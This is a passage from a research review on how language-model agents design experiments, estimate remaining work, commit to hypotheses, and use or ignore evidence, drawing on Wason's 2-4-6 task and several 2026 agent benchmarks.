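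The contrast with the repair tasks may come from what the model could check. A research agent can compare its answer with every clue in the question, but the reviewers in the repair study couldn't run the tests that decided success. An agent with a full set of measurements is more like the research agent, provided it compares its answer with them.

An agent can also get a good AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent to state confidence that matches its results. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. An agent needs the second ability to decide whether to trust its current hypothesis.

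In the research results, final confidence was the most informative of all, though it could still be too high overall. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that reported confidence is inflated because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. This tendency would make submission a bad time to ask an agent for its confidence, but the results suggest otherwise.

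### Optimistic estimates of the work left

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know how much budget they still need. The team recorded complete runs, replayed each one up to each of its turns, and at each point asked the same model for a range for the remaining budget needed. The model could also declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse.

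For a run that succeeded, a range from L to H earned a score only if it contained the true remaining cost, R:

score = 1 − (H − L)/R, or 0 if that is negative.

If a run still needs 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), a predicted range of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 scores zero and counts as an optimistic miss because it is entirely below 1,000.

Optimistic misses outnumbered pessimistic ones for all five models on all four tasks. The best hit rate was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. The models were also slow to recognise failure. When runs that eventually failed had used 60% of their budget, the models still rated more than 70% of them as feasible, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

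Some of the optimism may be statistical. A run that goes wrong can use many times the usual resources, while a lucky run can save only part of them, so a range centred on typical use will be too low more often than too high. This wouldn't explain why the models recognised failure so late.

Unlike budget utilisation, BAGEN shows how much more work the agent expected to need. An agent that thinks one more experiment will settle the question may see little use in the remaining five. But the same optimism can keep an agent working on a hopeless task, which is what Lin and colleagues observed. None of their tasks involved testing hypotheses about a hidden mechanism, so the link to early commitment is only a plausible guess.

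The verdict "impossible" was informative when it came. Ending each run at the first such verdict would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

### Similar activations across repeated runs

Mehta and Datta look for settling without asking the agent anything, by comparing its activations (the numbers it computes internally) across repeated runs. With hᵢ for the activations of run i at the last token of a given step, their measure is

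similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j.

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. Ten runs give 45 pairs of runs. Variation in run length is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean, so it is small for runs of 12 and 13 steps and large for runs of 5 and 25.

The negative correlation between similarity and variation in Llama-3.1-70B (−0.35) also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and Phi-3 (−0.36). On a second set of questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at the third step. Each of the last three figures comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest, so they probably overstate the relationship.

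Llama's correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and −0.02 on hard ones. Controlling for overlap in the text the runs retrieved left almost no correlation. Similarity also did not predict whether the runs would agree on an answer, so it reflects how consistently an agent works more than what it concludes.

Mehta and Datta also inserted text at the third step. Run lengths varied 28% less with an instruction to commit to a strategy than with filler of equal length, but the instruction didn't improve accuracy. The filler raised the internal similarity between runs from 0.922 to 0.979, while run lengths became, if anything, more variable. Evidently, runs can look more alike internally just because they contain the same extra text.

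Unlike hypothesis-data fit, this measure is available before the agent finishes and doesn't require a hypothesis that a program can run. With three partial runs per question, a monitor separated stable questions from variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Because a stable agent can still be wrong, Mehta and Datta call for checking correctness separately. In an experimental task, fit could be part of that check, since a stable agent that contradicts its own data has settled on something wrong. But each extra run needs its own experiments, and outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models.

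### The point after which the choice stays the same

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the point within a single decision at which a model settles on a move. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, reasoning in text before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose a direction each time. They defined the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the model's preferred direction never changes.

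Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also announced its choice in the text, the announcement came a median of 523 tokens after the commitment point. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore think the model was undecided for longer than it was.

When the model changed its preferred direction, it was rarely because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings. At each cut, it answered six questions about the current state. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred direction coincided with any answer changing from wrong to right or right to wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed right.

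*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) used a similar method on mathematics, logic and science questions and found a more sudden change in confidence. The sentence that most raised gpt-oss-20b's confidence typically raised it 4.6 times as much as the next one. The timing depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The paper includes only cases in which reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence, which favors large jumps. In the grid, preferences became firm gradually, after changing six times on average.

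Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, give some evidence that when a model settles on an answer early, its reasoning is often unsound. They cut reasoning off at 11 evenly spaced points, forced an answer at each, and measured how often it matched the final one. On common-sense questions, reasoning in which agreement didn't rise steadily contained 0.47 logical flaws on average, compared with 0.17 where it did. The gap remained when they counted only correct answers. On three harder sets of questions, the difference was only 10–30%. Their classification depends on whether agreement rises, so it can't distinguish a model that was sure from the start from one that wavered until the end.

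The commitment point shows when an agent settles on an answer, which budget utilisation cannot show because an agent can settle long before it stops. It has two weaknesses as a sign of premature commitment: researchers can locate it only after the reasoning has ended, and every decision has one by definition, including good decisions. The grid was also fully visible from the start, so the model received no new evidence that it could have ignored.

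A model can also change its choice after settling on it. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. This changed the model's preference in 62.5% of the cases where it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. Across all cases, a neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time.

Finding a commitment point for a whole experimental run would be easier, because agents in CausaLab and Eleusis write down a hypothesis at every step. Researchers could find the step after which an agent's hypothesis stops changing, then check whether later measurements contradict the hypothesis. In CausaLab, however, an agent could appear committed simply because it was following the instruction to copy its previous hypothesis forward.

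## Choosing experiments that cannot refute the favoured hypothesis

An agent that runs only experiments whose results its hypothesis predicts may never see that hypothesis fail, so it has little reason to keep experimenting. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, and several groups have now looked for it in language models.

Choosing experiments that could not refute its hypothesis could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash settled on a wrong formula in PhysGym after apparently varying only one input. This habit explains much less about the failed CausaLab runs, because most of the agents in those runs had already made a measurement that refuted their equation.

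### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They wrote down their reason for each set and were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

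One 19-year-old student announced five rules in 17 minutes:

| Sets she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes, all | Add two each time |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the average of the others |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes, both | Neighboring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time |
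| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size (correct) |

Her first four sets all went up by two, so they fitted both "add two" and "increasing order". Each time her rule was wrong, she found out from Wason. An agent in CausaLab gets no such feedback before it submits.

Only six students were right at their first announcement. Wason counted how many of each student's sets were incompatible with the reasons they had given, and divided by the number that were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for those six students and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. (One student never announced a rule.)

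The students who were wrong also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets compared with 8.0 for those who were right. For 18 of these 22 students, the reason they gave for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced. This looks a lot like early commitment, but the instructions may have contributed, because they asked students to use as few sets as possible.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

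Wason chose his example so that almost any rule it suggests is narrower than the true one. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students' strategy is often a good one elsewhere. They call a test positive if the hypothesis predicts a "yes" and negative if it predicts a "no". Which kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Suppose the hypothesis is "increasing by 2":

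| True rule | The hypothesis is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes (2 4 7 fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes (1 3 5 doesn't fit) | No |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Yes (1 3 5 doesn't fit) | Yes (4 6 2 fits) |
| Decreasing numbers | Entirely wrong | Yes, every time | Yes (6 4 2 fits) |
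| Increasing by 2 | Correct | No | No |

The fourth case can't occur in Wason's task, because the student already knows that 2 4 6 fits. One of her positive tests did fail. Her third rule, equal differences, allowed descending numbers, so 12 8 4 should have fitted, but it didn't.

Positive tests are often the more likely kind to expose an error. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the true rule covers 100 of them, and the hypothesis also covers 100 but gets only 60 of those right. A random positive test refutes the hypothesis 40% of the time (40 cases out of 100). A random negative test has to find one of the 40 missed cases among the other 900, so it succeeds only 4% of the time. In general, if the rule and the hypothesis each cover a share p of all cases,

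chance that a positive test refutes / chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p)/p,

which is 9 in this example and greater than 1 whenever p is below one half.

Positive testing still served Wason's students poorly, because their hypotheses were much too narrow. About a sixth of all triples are in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up by exactly two. Some positive tests are good tests, though, so counting positive tests does not measure how many tests were bad. Klayman and Ha distinguish between testing cases that should not fit the rule if the hypothesis is true and testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, and only the second is good advice in general.

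### Wason's task with language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eight models. They ran three of the models both with and without a thinking phase, so their results have eleven entries. Each game starts with a triple that satisfies four possible rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, the numbers −77, 75, −47 are all odd, have the largest in the middle, have mixed signs and include a multiple of 3.

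The model alternates between stating its current guess and testing a triple for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses and can't end the game early, so the study measures how models choose tests, not when they stop. A game counts as solved if any guess is right.

The researchers adapted Wason's ratio, dividing the number of tests incompatible with the model's current guess by the number of compatible ones. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible test for every four compatible ones. They also tried a prompt called Think-in-Opposites, which has the model pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is the opposite in that respect. These are the results for the six thinking models, each over 80 games:

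| Model | Ratio | Rules found | Ratio with the opposites prompt | Rules found with the opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 0.35 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 0.26 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 0.54 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 0.48 | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 0.75 | 78% |

All the ratios are below 1, so every model mostly ran tests that should succeed if its guess was right. Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but that could be because stronger models are better at both.

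The researchers ran each of the three Qwen3 models with and without thinking. Without thinking, the models had much higher ratios (0.35, 0.72 and 0.50) but found fewer rules (6%, 23% and 33%). Thinking therefore helped these models even though it made their tests more one-sided. Results were also mixed when comparing games played by the same model. Four of the six thinking models had a higher ratio in solved games than in unsolved ones, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had a lower one.

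The ratio also penalises some sensible tests. One hidden rule is "all end with 1", which only one triple in a thousand satisfies. If a model guesses "all odd" in that game, its hypothesis is too broad, and only positive tests can refute it.

#### Prompts and training against one-sided tests

Another prompt, Dual-Goal, asks the model to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which are all the others. According to the paper's summary, the two prompts raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six thinking models. For the five entries without thinking, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

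Where the prompts work, they may do so without making models more likely to try to refute their own hypotheses. QwQ-32B found more rules with the opposites prompt, although its ratio barely changed. In an earlier experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, people given the DAX and MED labels ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet solved Wason's task much more often. They treated the labels as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. Having a second hypothesis may have helped them more than trying to disprove the first.

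Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models to imitate tests produced under the opposites prompt, so that they would test this way without being prompted. The trained models found more number rules. They also got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, a different task, though prompting improved performance on that task more than training did.

On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the trained 8B model solved 60% within five retries, compared with 33% for the original. The 32B model's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. But the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong, whereas an agent running experiments has to discover that for itself.

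#### Exceptions added to a refuted rule

A refuting result is of little use if the agent patches its hypothesis to accommodate it. In *Numberwang*, a pilot experiment with 11 models available in late 2024, models played a game with hidden rules about lists of numbers, and some responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to their rule instead of dropping it. In the 2-4-6 task, such a model might learn that 1 2 3 fits and change its rule from "increasing by 2" to "increasing by 2, or by 1 if the first number is 1".

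Adding an exception isn't always a mistake. One of the ten hidden rules was "a multiple of 3 or 5, but not of 15", which a player could reasonably reach by starting with "a multiple of 3 or 5" and adding the exception. But a rule with enough exceptions can fit any finite set of results.

The models found 11% of the rules on average, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four of the ten. Their instructions were to try to falsify their hypotheses and avoid confirmation bias, but they did not do so consistently. In about a quarter of the cases, the models failed because they produced output that the program couldn't read. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced all 11 models tested.

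### Finding a category from examples

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) introduces a game in which the first guess is nearly always too narrow, as in Wason's original task. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier, and has to find the hidden category they belong to. In this example the category is "animal", but all three items are vertebrates, so a player is likely to guess something like "vertebrate" first.

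If the player then tests a dog, a trout and an eagle, the answer is bound to be yes. Testing an ant, a crab and a spider also gets a yes, which refutes "vertebrate" because none of the three has a backbone. Testing a hammer, a chair and a lamp is also a negative test, but it gets a no, which does not refute the guess.

The researchers ran 12 models on 100 games of up to 20 turns each. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the categories, and 27% of its tests were positive. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without built-in reasoning, found 41%. In the models without built-in reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78.

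This is stronger evidence than the number game for two reasons. First, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare the player's hypothesis with the true category at every turn. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so positive tests were usually the wrong choice. Second, they compared individual games while allowing for differences between models. They estimate that the odds of success in a game with 75% positive tests are about an eighth of those in a game with 25%.

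In failed games, the models also more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped the true category. Either kind of test can refute such hypotheses, so the choice of tests was not the only problem. Some models proposed rules about the spelling of the words instead of their meaning, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of its failed games. But failed games run to the last turn, which gives a model more chances to make an odd guess. A model may also try spelling because it has run out of better ideas.

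### Expected information gain

Whether a test is positive or negative depends on one hypothesis, but how much it can teach depends on the alternatives too. Expected information gain measures this. Lindley proposed it in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an agent is about which hypothesis is true:

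H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(y) × H(after result y).

Suppose an agent in Wason's task thinks "increasing by 2" and "increasing" are equally likely, and rules out everything else. The entropy of its beliefs is 1 bit.

| Test | "Increasing by 2" predicts | "Increasing" predicts | Expected gain |
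|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12 | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| 6 4 2 | No | No | 0 bits |
| 1 2 3 | No | Yes | 1 bit |

The last two are both negative tests of "increasing by 2", so they would count equally in Jhaveri and colleagues' ratio, but only 1 2 3 can give the agent any information. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that the gain can also be calculated from uncertainty about the outcome. When there is no noise, the gain equals that uncertainty, so an agent that is sure how an experiment will turn out expects to learn nothing from it. The information scores in ZendoWorld, where the agents did worse than random in the text-only games, are a version of this measure.

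An overconfident agent underestimates how informative a good experiment would be. If it is 99% sure that the rule is "increasing by 2" and gives the other 1% to "increasing", its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so it can't expect to gain more than that from testing 1 2 3. If it has never considered "increasing", it expects to learn nothing from any test, including the one that would prove it wrong.

Repeating an experiment has some value when the answers are noisy. If the answers are wrong 10% of the time, testing 1 2 3 once gives an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, and testing it again adds another 0.21 bits.

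### Stronger agents choose informative experiments

Some agents choose good experiments when they are given a list of the alternative hypotheses. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave ten models a list of 20 possible mechanisms for a catalysed reaction. In each of five rounds, the model set the starting amounts of the substrate (the starting material), product and catalyst. A simulation then returned noisy measurements, and a fitting program calculated how well each of the 20 mechanisms matched all the data so far.

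A run counts as correct if the true mechanism fits the collected data best, whatever the agent concludes. The accuracy score therefore measures almost only the quality of the experiments, which is unusual among these benchmarks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat two automatic baselines. One spreads five experiments evenly over the possible conditions in advance. The other, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to predict which conditions will leave the least uncertainty about the mechanism. Bayesian optimisation was the weaker baseline, perhaps because it could use earlier results to choose only three of its five experiments. A program that simulated the candidate mechanisms and picked the experiment with the highest approximate expected information gain did better than any of the agents.

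GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the fixed spread, four other models performed close to Bayesian optimisation, and Qwen3-32B did worse than either method. To find out why, the researchers had two language models score the agents' written reasoning on four steps. Nearly all the agents correctly updated their judgement of which mechanisms were still plausible, and most could explain how those mechanisms differed. The weaker agents had more trouble predicting what each mechanism would do in an experiment and designing an experiment to tell them apart.

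In one pair of runs, two agents had narrowed the same reaction down to the same few mechanisms. One proposed limiting the substrate, because one of the mechanisms needs an extra substrate molecule and should slow down or stall without it. The other asked the right question, which was whether the catalyst's activation was reversible, but proposed adding product. That was a poor test because product is not directly involved in the difference between reversible and irreversible activation.

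Design scores correlated with accuracy at 0.92 across the ten models. The reliability of those scores is less certain, because one of two human experts agreed with them closely and the other only moderately. An agent can apparently write a better justification without choosing a better experiment. When the researchers spelled out the four steps in the prompt for nine of the models, scores for prediction rose in all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, with no clear improvement for any model.

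These agents may also look better than those in Wason's task because they start with the complete list of alternatives. An agent looking for an unknown rule has to come up with the alternatives itself, and if it thinks of only one hypothesis, it has nothing to compare that hypothesis with.

### Repeating too much and too little

A shortage of alternatives also explains much of what *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) found in a simulated protein laboratory. The agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each written as a string of four letters. Measurements are noisy, so a high reading may be luck. For each measurement, the agent can test a new candidate or re-test an earlier one. It submits a final pick rather than a hidden rule, but it still has to decide which experiment will teach it the most.

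The researchers compared five models with simple scripted strategies. The first two columns are for a computer-generated set of candidates, the best of which scores 8.76. The other two are for real data on the protein GB1, with the names scrambled.

| Player | Share of re-tests, generated | Final pick, generated | Share of re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
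| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used most of their measurements on re-tests. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run. Noise can't fully explain the re-testing, because these models still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on it when the readings were exact.

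New candidates that worked were hard to find, however. Only 7% of all candidates work, and the laboratory rejects orders for the rest. Even among candidates one letter away from a working one, about three quarters fail in the generated set. A model choosing among them at random would have four orders rejected in a row, and so lose the measurement, about 30% of the time. Taking that risk is still better than measuring the same candidate again, which is certain to give no new information.

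Karim and Keon tested several explanations for the re-testing. Giving the three models a running summary of their readings, or a note on how the candidates' values arise, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut that share sharply and, on GB1, raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points each. These models had been re-testing largely because they had run short of other things to try.

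Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake. It explored about as well as the simple script on the generated set, but in 78% of its runs there it picked a winner it had measured only once. The researchers replayed those runs using the last four measurements to re-test the leading candidates. The re-tests recovered at most about a quarter of what the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate, because by then it had dozens of candidates with a single reading each and could re-test only a few.

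## Evidence that agents hold but do not use

An agent can run the right experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most of the failed CausaLab runs may be examples, since they ended with an equation that the agent's own measurements contradicted. It is unclear from these runs whether the agents overlooked those measurements or misunderstood them.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for a hidden fault in simulated organisms. The researchers could simulate every experiment an agent might have run, so they knew which ones would have helped expose the fault and which of those the agent ran. They conclude that agents usually collect revealing evidence but can't work out what results each possible fault would produce. That explanation fits many of the failures, but in more than a third of them the agent never tested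 the faulty part.

### Organisms with a hidden fault

Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits. A program generates the network and invents all the names, so an agent can't rely on what it knows about real biology. One part is faulty, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off. The fault pushes at least one trait outside its healthy range.

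In each experiment the agent blocks, weakens or boosts genes, or switches on signals, and then reads the three traits. The budget is 31 experiments, enough to test every gene and signal once with eight left over. The agent then has one chance to name the faulty part and the type of fault. It can try a "rescue", an intervention meant to return the traits to normal, only after giving that answer. This order stops an agent from finding a cure by trial and error and reasoning backward to the cause.

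The diagnosis and rescue scores below are for 20 organisms of medium difficulty. The budget figures cover all 60 organisms, or 420 sessions across the seven models.

| Model | Budget used | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 35% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 75% | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 15% | 40% |
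| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 7.5% | 10% |

Most of the models were much better at curing the organism than at explaining what was wrong with it. (GPT-4o was bad at both. Doing nothing would have scored 15% on rescue, because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that noise could move it inside.)

*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on the benchmark, gives an example. After 21 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. It blocked G012, and every trait returned to normal, but the actual fault was that a different gene, G018, was stuck low. If a gene that normally restrains another goes silent, blocking the second gene will relieve the symptoms without fixing the cause.

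In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), coding agents tried to rediscover a known physics quantity used to identify particles. In 8 of 28 attempts, their results looked right but rested on faulty reasoning that broke down when conditions changed.

### Too few experiments, or no useful ones

Gogleva and colleagues first checked whether the agents had simply run too few experiments. The average number of experiments per session ranged from 7.4 for GPT-4o to 24.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and models that ran more tended to diagnose better. But this pattern did not hold among sessions by the same model. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer (correlation −0.05). Testing a larger share of the genes also made little difference.

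This means that a short session is not a sign of a wrong diagnosis, as the stopping points in CausaLab also suggested. It doesn't prove that extra experiments are useless, because an agent may keep going when the organism is puzzling, and the longer sessions would then tend to be the harder ones.

The researchers then checked whether the available experiments could identify the fault. For each organism, they listed every other fault that would produce nearly the same initial symptoms, and simulated every permitted intervention under each of these rivals. They counted an experiment as ruling out a rival if the rival and the true fault would give readings more than 0.10 apart on at least one trait, where a healthy reading is about 0.5. Fourteen organisms had no rival faults. In another 39, experiments could rule out every rival, and in the remaining seven, at least one rival could not be ruled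 out. The fault was therefore identifiable in 53 of the 60 organisms.

However, this measure of identifiability assumes knowledge of how the genes are connected. In the 14 organisms without rivals, someone with that knowledge could name the fault from the initial symptoms without running any experiments. The agents got 31% of these right, almost the same as the 30% they got right when there were rivals to rule out. Much of their difficulty was probably in working out the network.

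### Discriminating results that changed nothing

For 43 of the organisms, some experiments could rule out at least one rival diagnosis. The agents ran 6,596 experiments on these organisms before committing to a diagnosis, and 24.1% of those experiments could rule out a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. This weak preference is consistent with the one-sided testing that other researchers found in Wason's task.

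An agent that runs enough experiments will find something useful even if it chooses them almost at random. In 91% of the sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before its diagnosis, and it typically ran another 16 after the first. It still diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions.

This is the main support for the claim that agents waste evidence, but it's weaker than it looks because one discriminating result may rule out only one rival hypothesis. Of the 39 fully resolvable organisms, 15 need more than one experiment to rule out every rival. The agent may also go on to blame a part that its discriminating experiment did not rule out.

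The researchers' main example has this problem. The agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each reading was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still diagnosed a fault in G008. But none of its single-gene tests up to that point met the researchers' standard for separating the two faults. The agent ran a decisive experiment only after submitting its diagnosis. The reading was 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 predicted 0.79. The agent committed prematurely, because it had enough budget to run that experiment before submitting.

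The organisms with a faulty signal are a better example of wasted evidence. A signal that never switches off can look just like a gene stuck high. Switching the signal on can tell them apart, because this should have no further effect if the signal is already on. In 36 of the 56 sessions with such organisms, the agent ran this test before its diagnosis. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit, and it got half credit for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

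The instructions listed signals as possible culprits, so the agents had no reason to rule them out. They may have misread the result, since a signal that has no influence on the traits would also produce no change. (These figures come from the original version of LUCA. Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed some problems with it and warn that performance figures may change.)

### Testing the faulty part in both directions

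The successful sessions had one clear feature in common. In most of them, the agent had pushed the faulty part both up and down before making its diagnosis:

| How the agent tested the faulty part | Sessions | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

The order was the same for every model, and accuracy after testing in both directions ranged from 53% for GPT-5.1 to 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1.

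Testing a gene in both directions might help because either test alone leaves more than one explanation open. If a gene is stuck high, boosting it should change the trait little, while blocking it should change the trait a lot. If a healthy gene affects the trait, both tests would usually change the trait, and if a gene has no influence, neither would.

But Gogleva and colleagues caution that this is only an association. An agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the second test may be a sign that the agent has nearly solved the problem. The G008 session also shows that agents can test a healthy gene thoroughly and still blame it.

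### Replaying the records

To find where the reasoning fails, the researchers took one real session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off just before the diagnosis. All seven models then read the same records, which contained a median of 22 experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 42 of the records and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the other one.

A made-up example shows how a model has to interpret such a record. Suppose a trait reads 0.80 instead of a healthy 0.50 because either gene A or gene B is stuck high. The agent blocks A, and the reading drops to 0.55. Blocking A should give about 0.55 if A is the faulty gene and about 0.70 if B is, so the result points to A. The agent can easily compare the reading with these predictions, but deriving them is harder because it has to know how much a healthy A contributes to the trait and whether A acts on the trait through B.

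The simplest tests supplied both predictions and a single result. On 69 results that distinguished between the predictions, every model chose the right fault at least 97% of the time. When the researchers also assigned a working hypothesis, every model kept or dropped it as the result required, except DeepSeek V3, which gave up a correct hypothesis about a quarter of the time. The models did not cling to assigned hypotheses, though an agent might defend a hypothesis more firmly if it had proposed it. If anything, they chose a fault too readily. When the two predictions were too close for the result to decide between them, the models recognized this only 30–53% of the time.

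The harder tests used the full record. The table shows the percentage of the 43 faults that each model identified, with a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points.

| Model | Two candidates, with predictions | Two candidates only | No candidates | Its own live sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |
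| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |

When the models had the predictions for every experiment in the record, they could find the decisive result. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51–74%, where chance is 50%. A second set of records, from Qwen 3.5, gave the same median difference of 35 points. The researchers conclude that models can find and interpret decisive evidence but struggle to derive the predictions for each rival fault. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the general problem that an agent can have the evidence it needs but not yet the comparison that would make sense of it.

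It's less certain that the models could have derived the predictions from the record they had. The researchers calculated the predictions from the true network, so supplying them may have added information that wasn't in the record. The LUCA paper acknowledges that different networks can fit the same results. The study doesn't report how well a perfect reasoner would do with the record alone, so we can't tell how much of the drop is a failure of reasoning. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to reconstruct a network of 20 genes.

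Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of the records when it could choose any of dozens of faults, but in only 53% when it had to choose between two. Choosing between two should be easier, so the form of the question probably affected the answers.

The last two columns are the most relevant to early commitment. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 58% of the time both in its live sessions and when it read the records afresh, and nearly all of those records were its own. It did no better when it had no earlier hypothesis, which suggests that attachment to an early hypothesis was not what limited its accuracy.

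The five weaker models averaged 18% in live sessions and 51% with the supplied records. Some of that gain may come from reading a tidy list of results instead of a long series of tool calls, but it also suggests that these models' own experiments had produced much poorer evidence.

### An audit of 25,000 runs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for ignored evidence in a much wider range of tasks. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks mostly require following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

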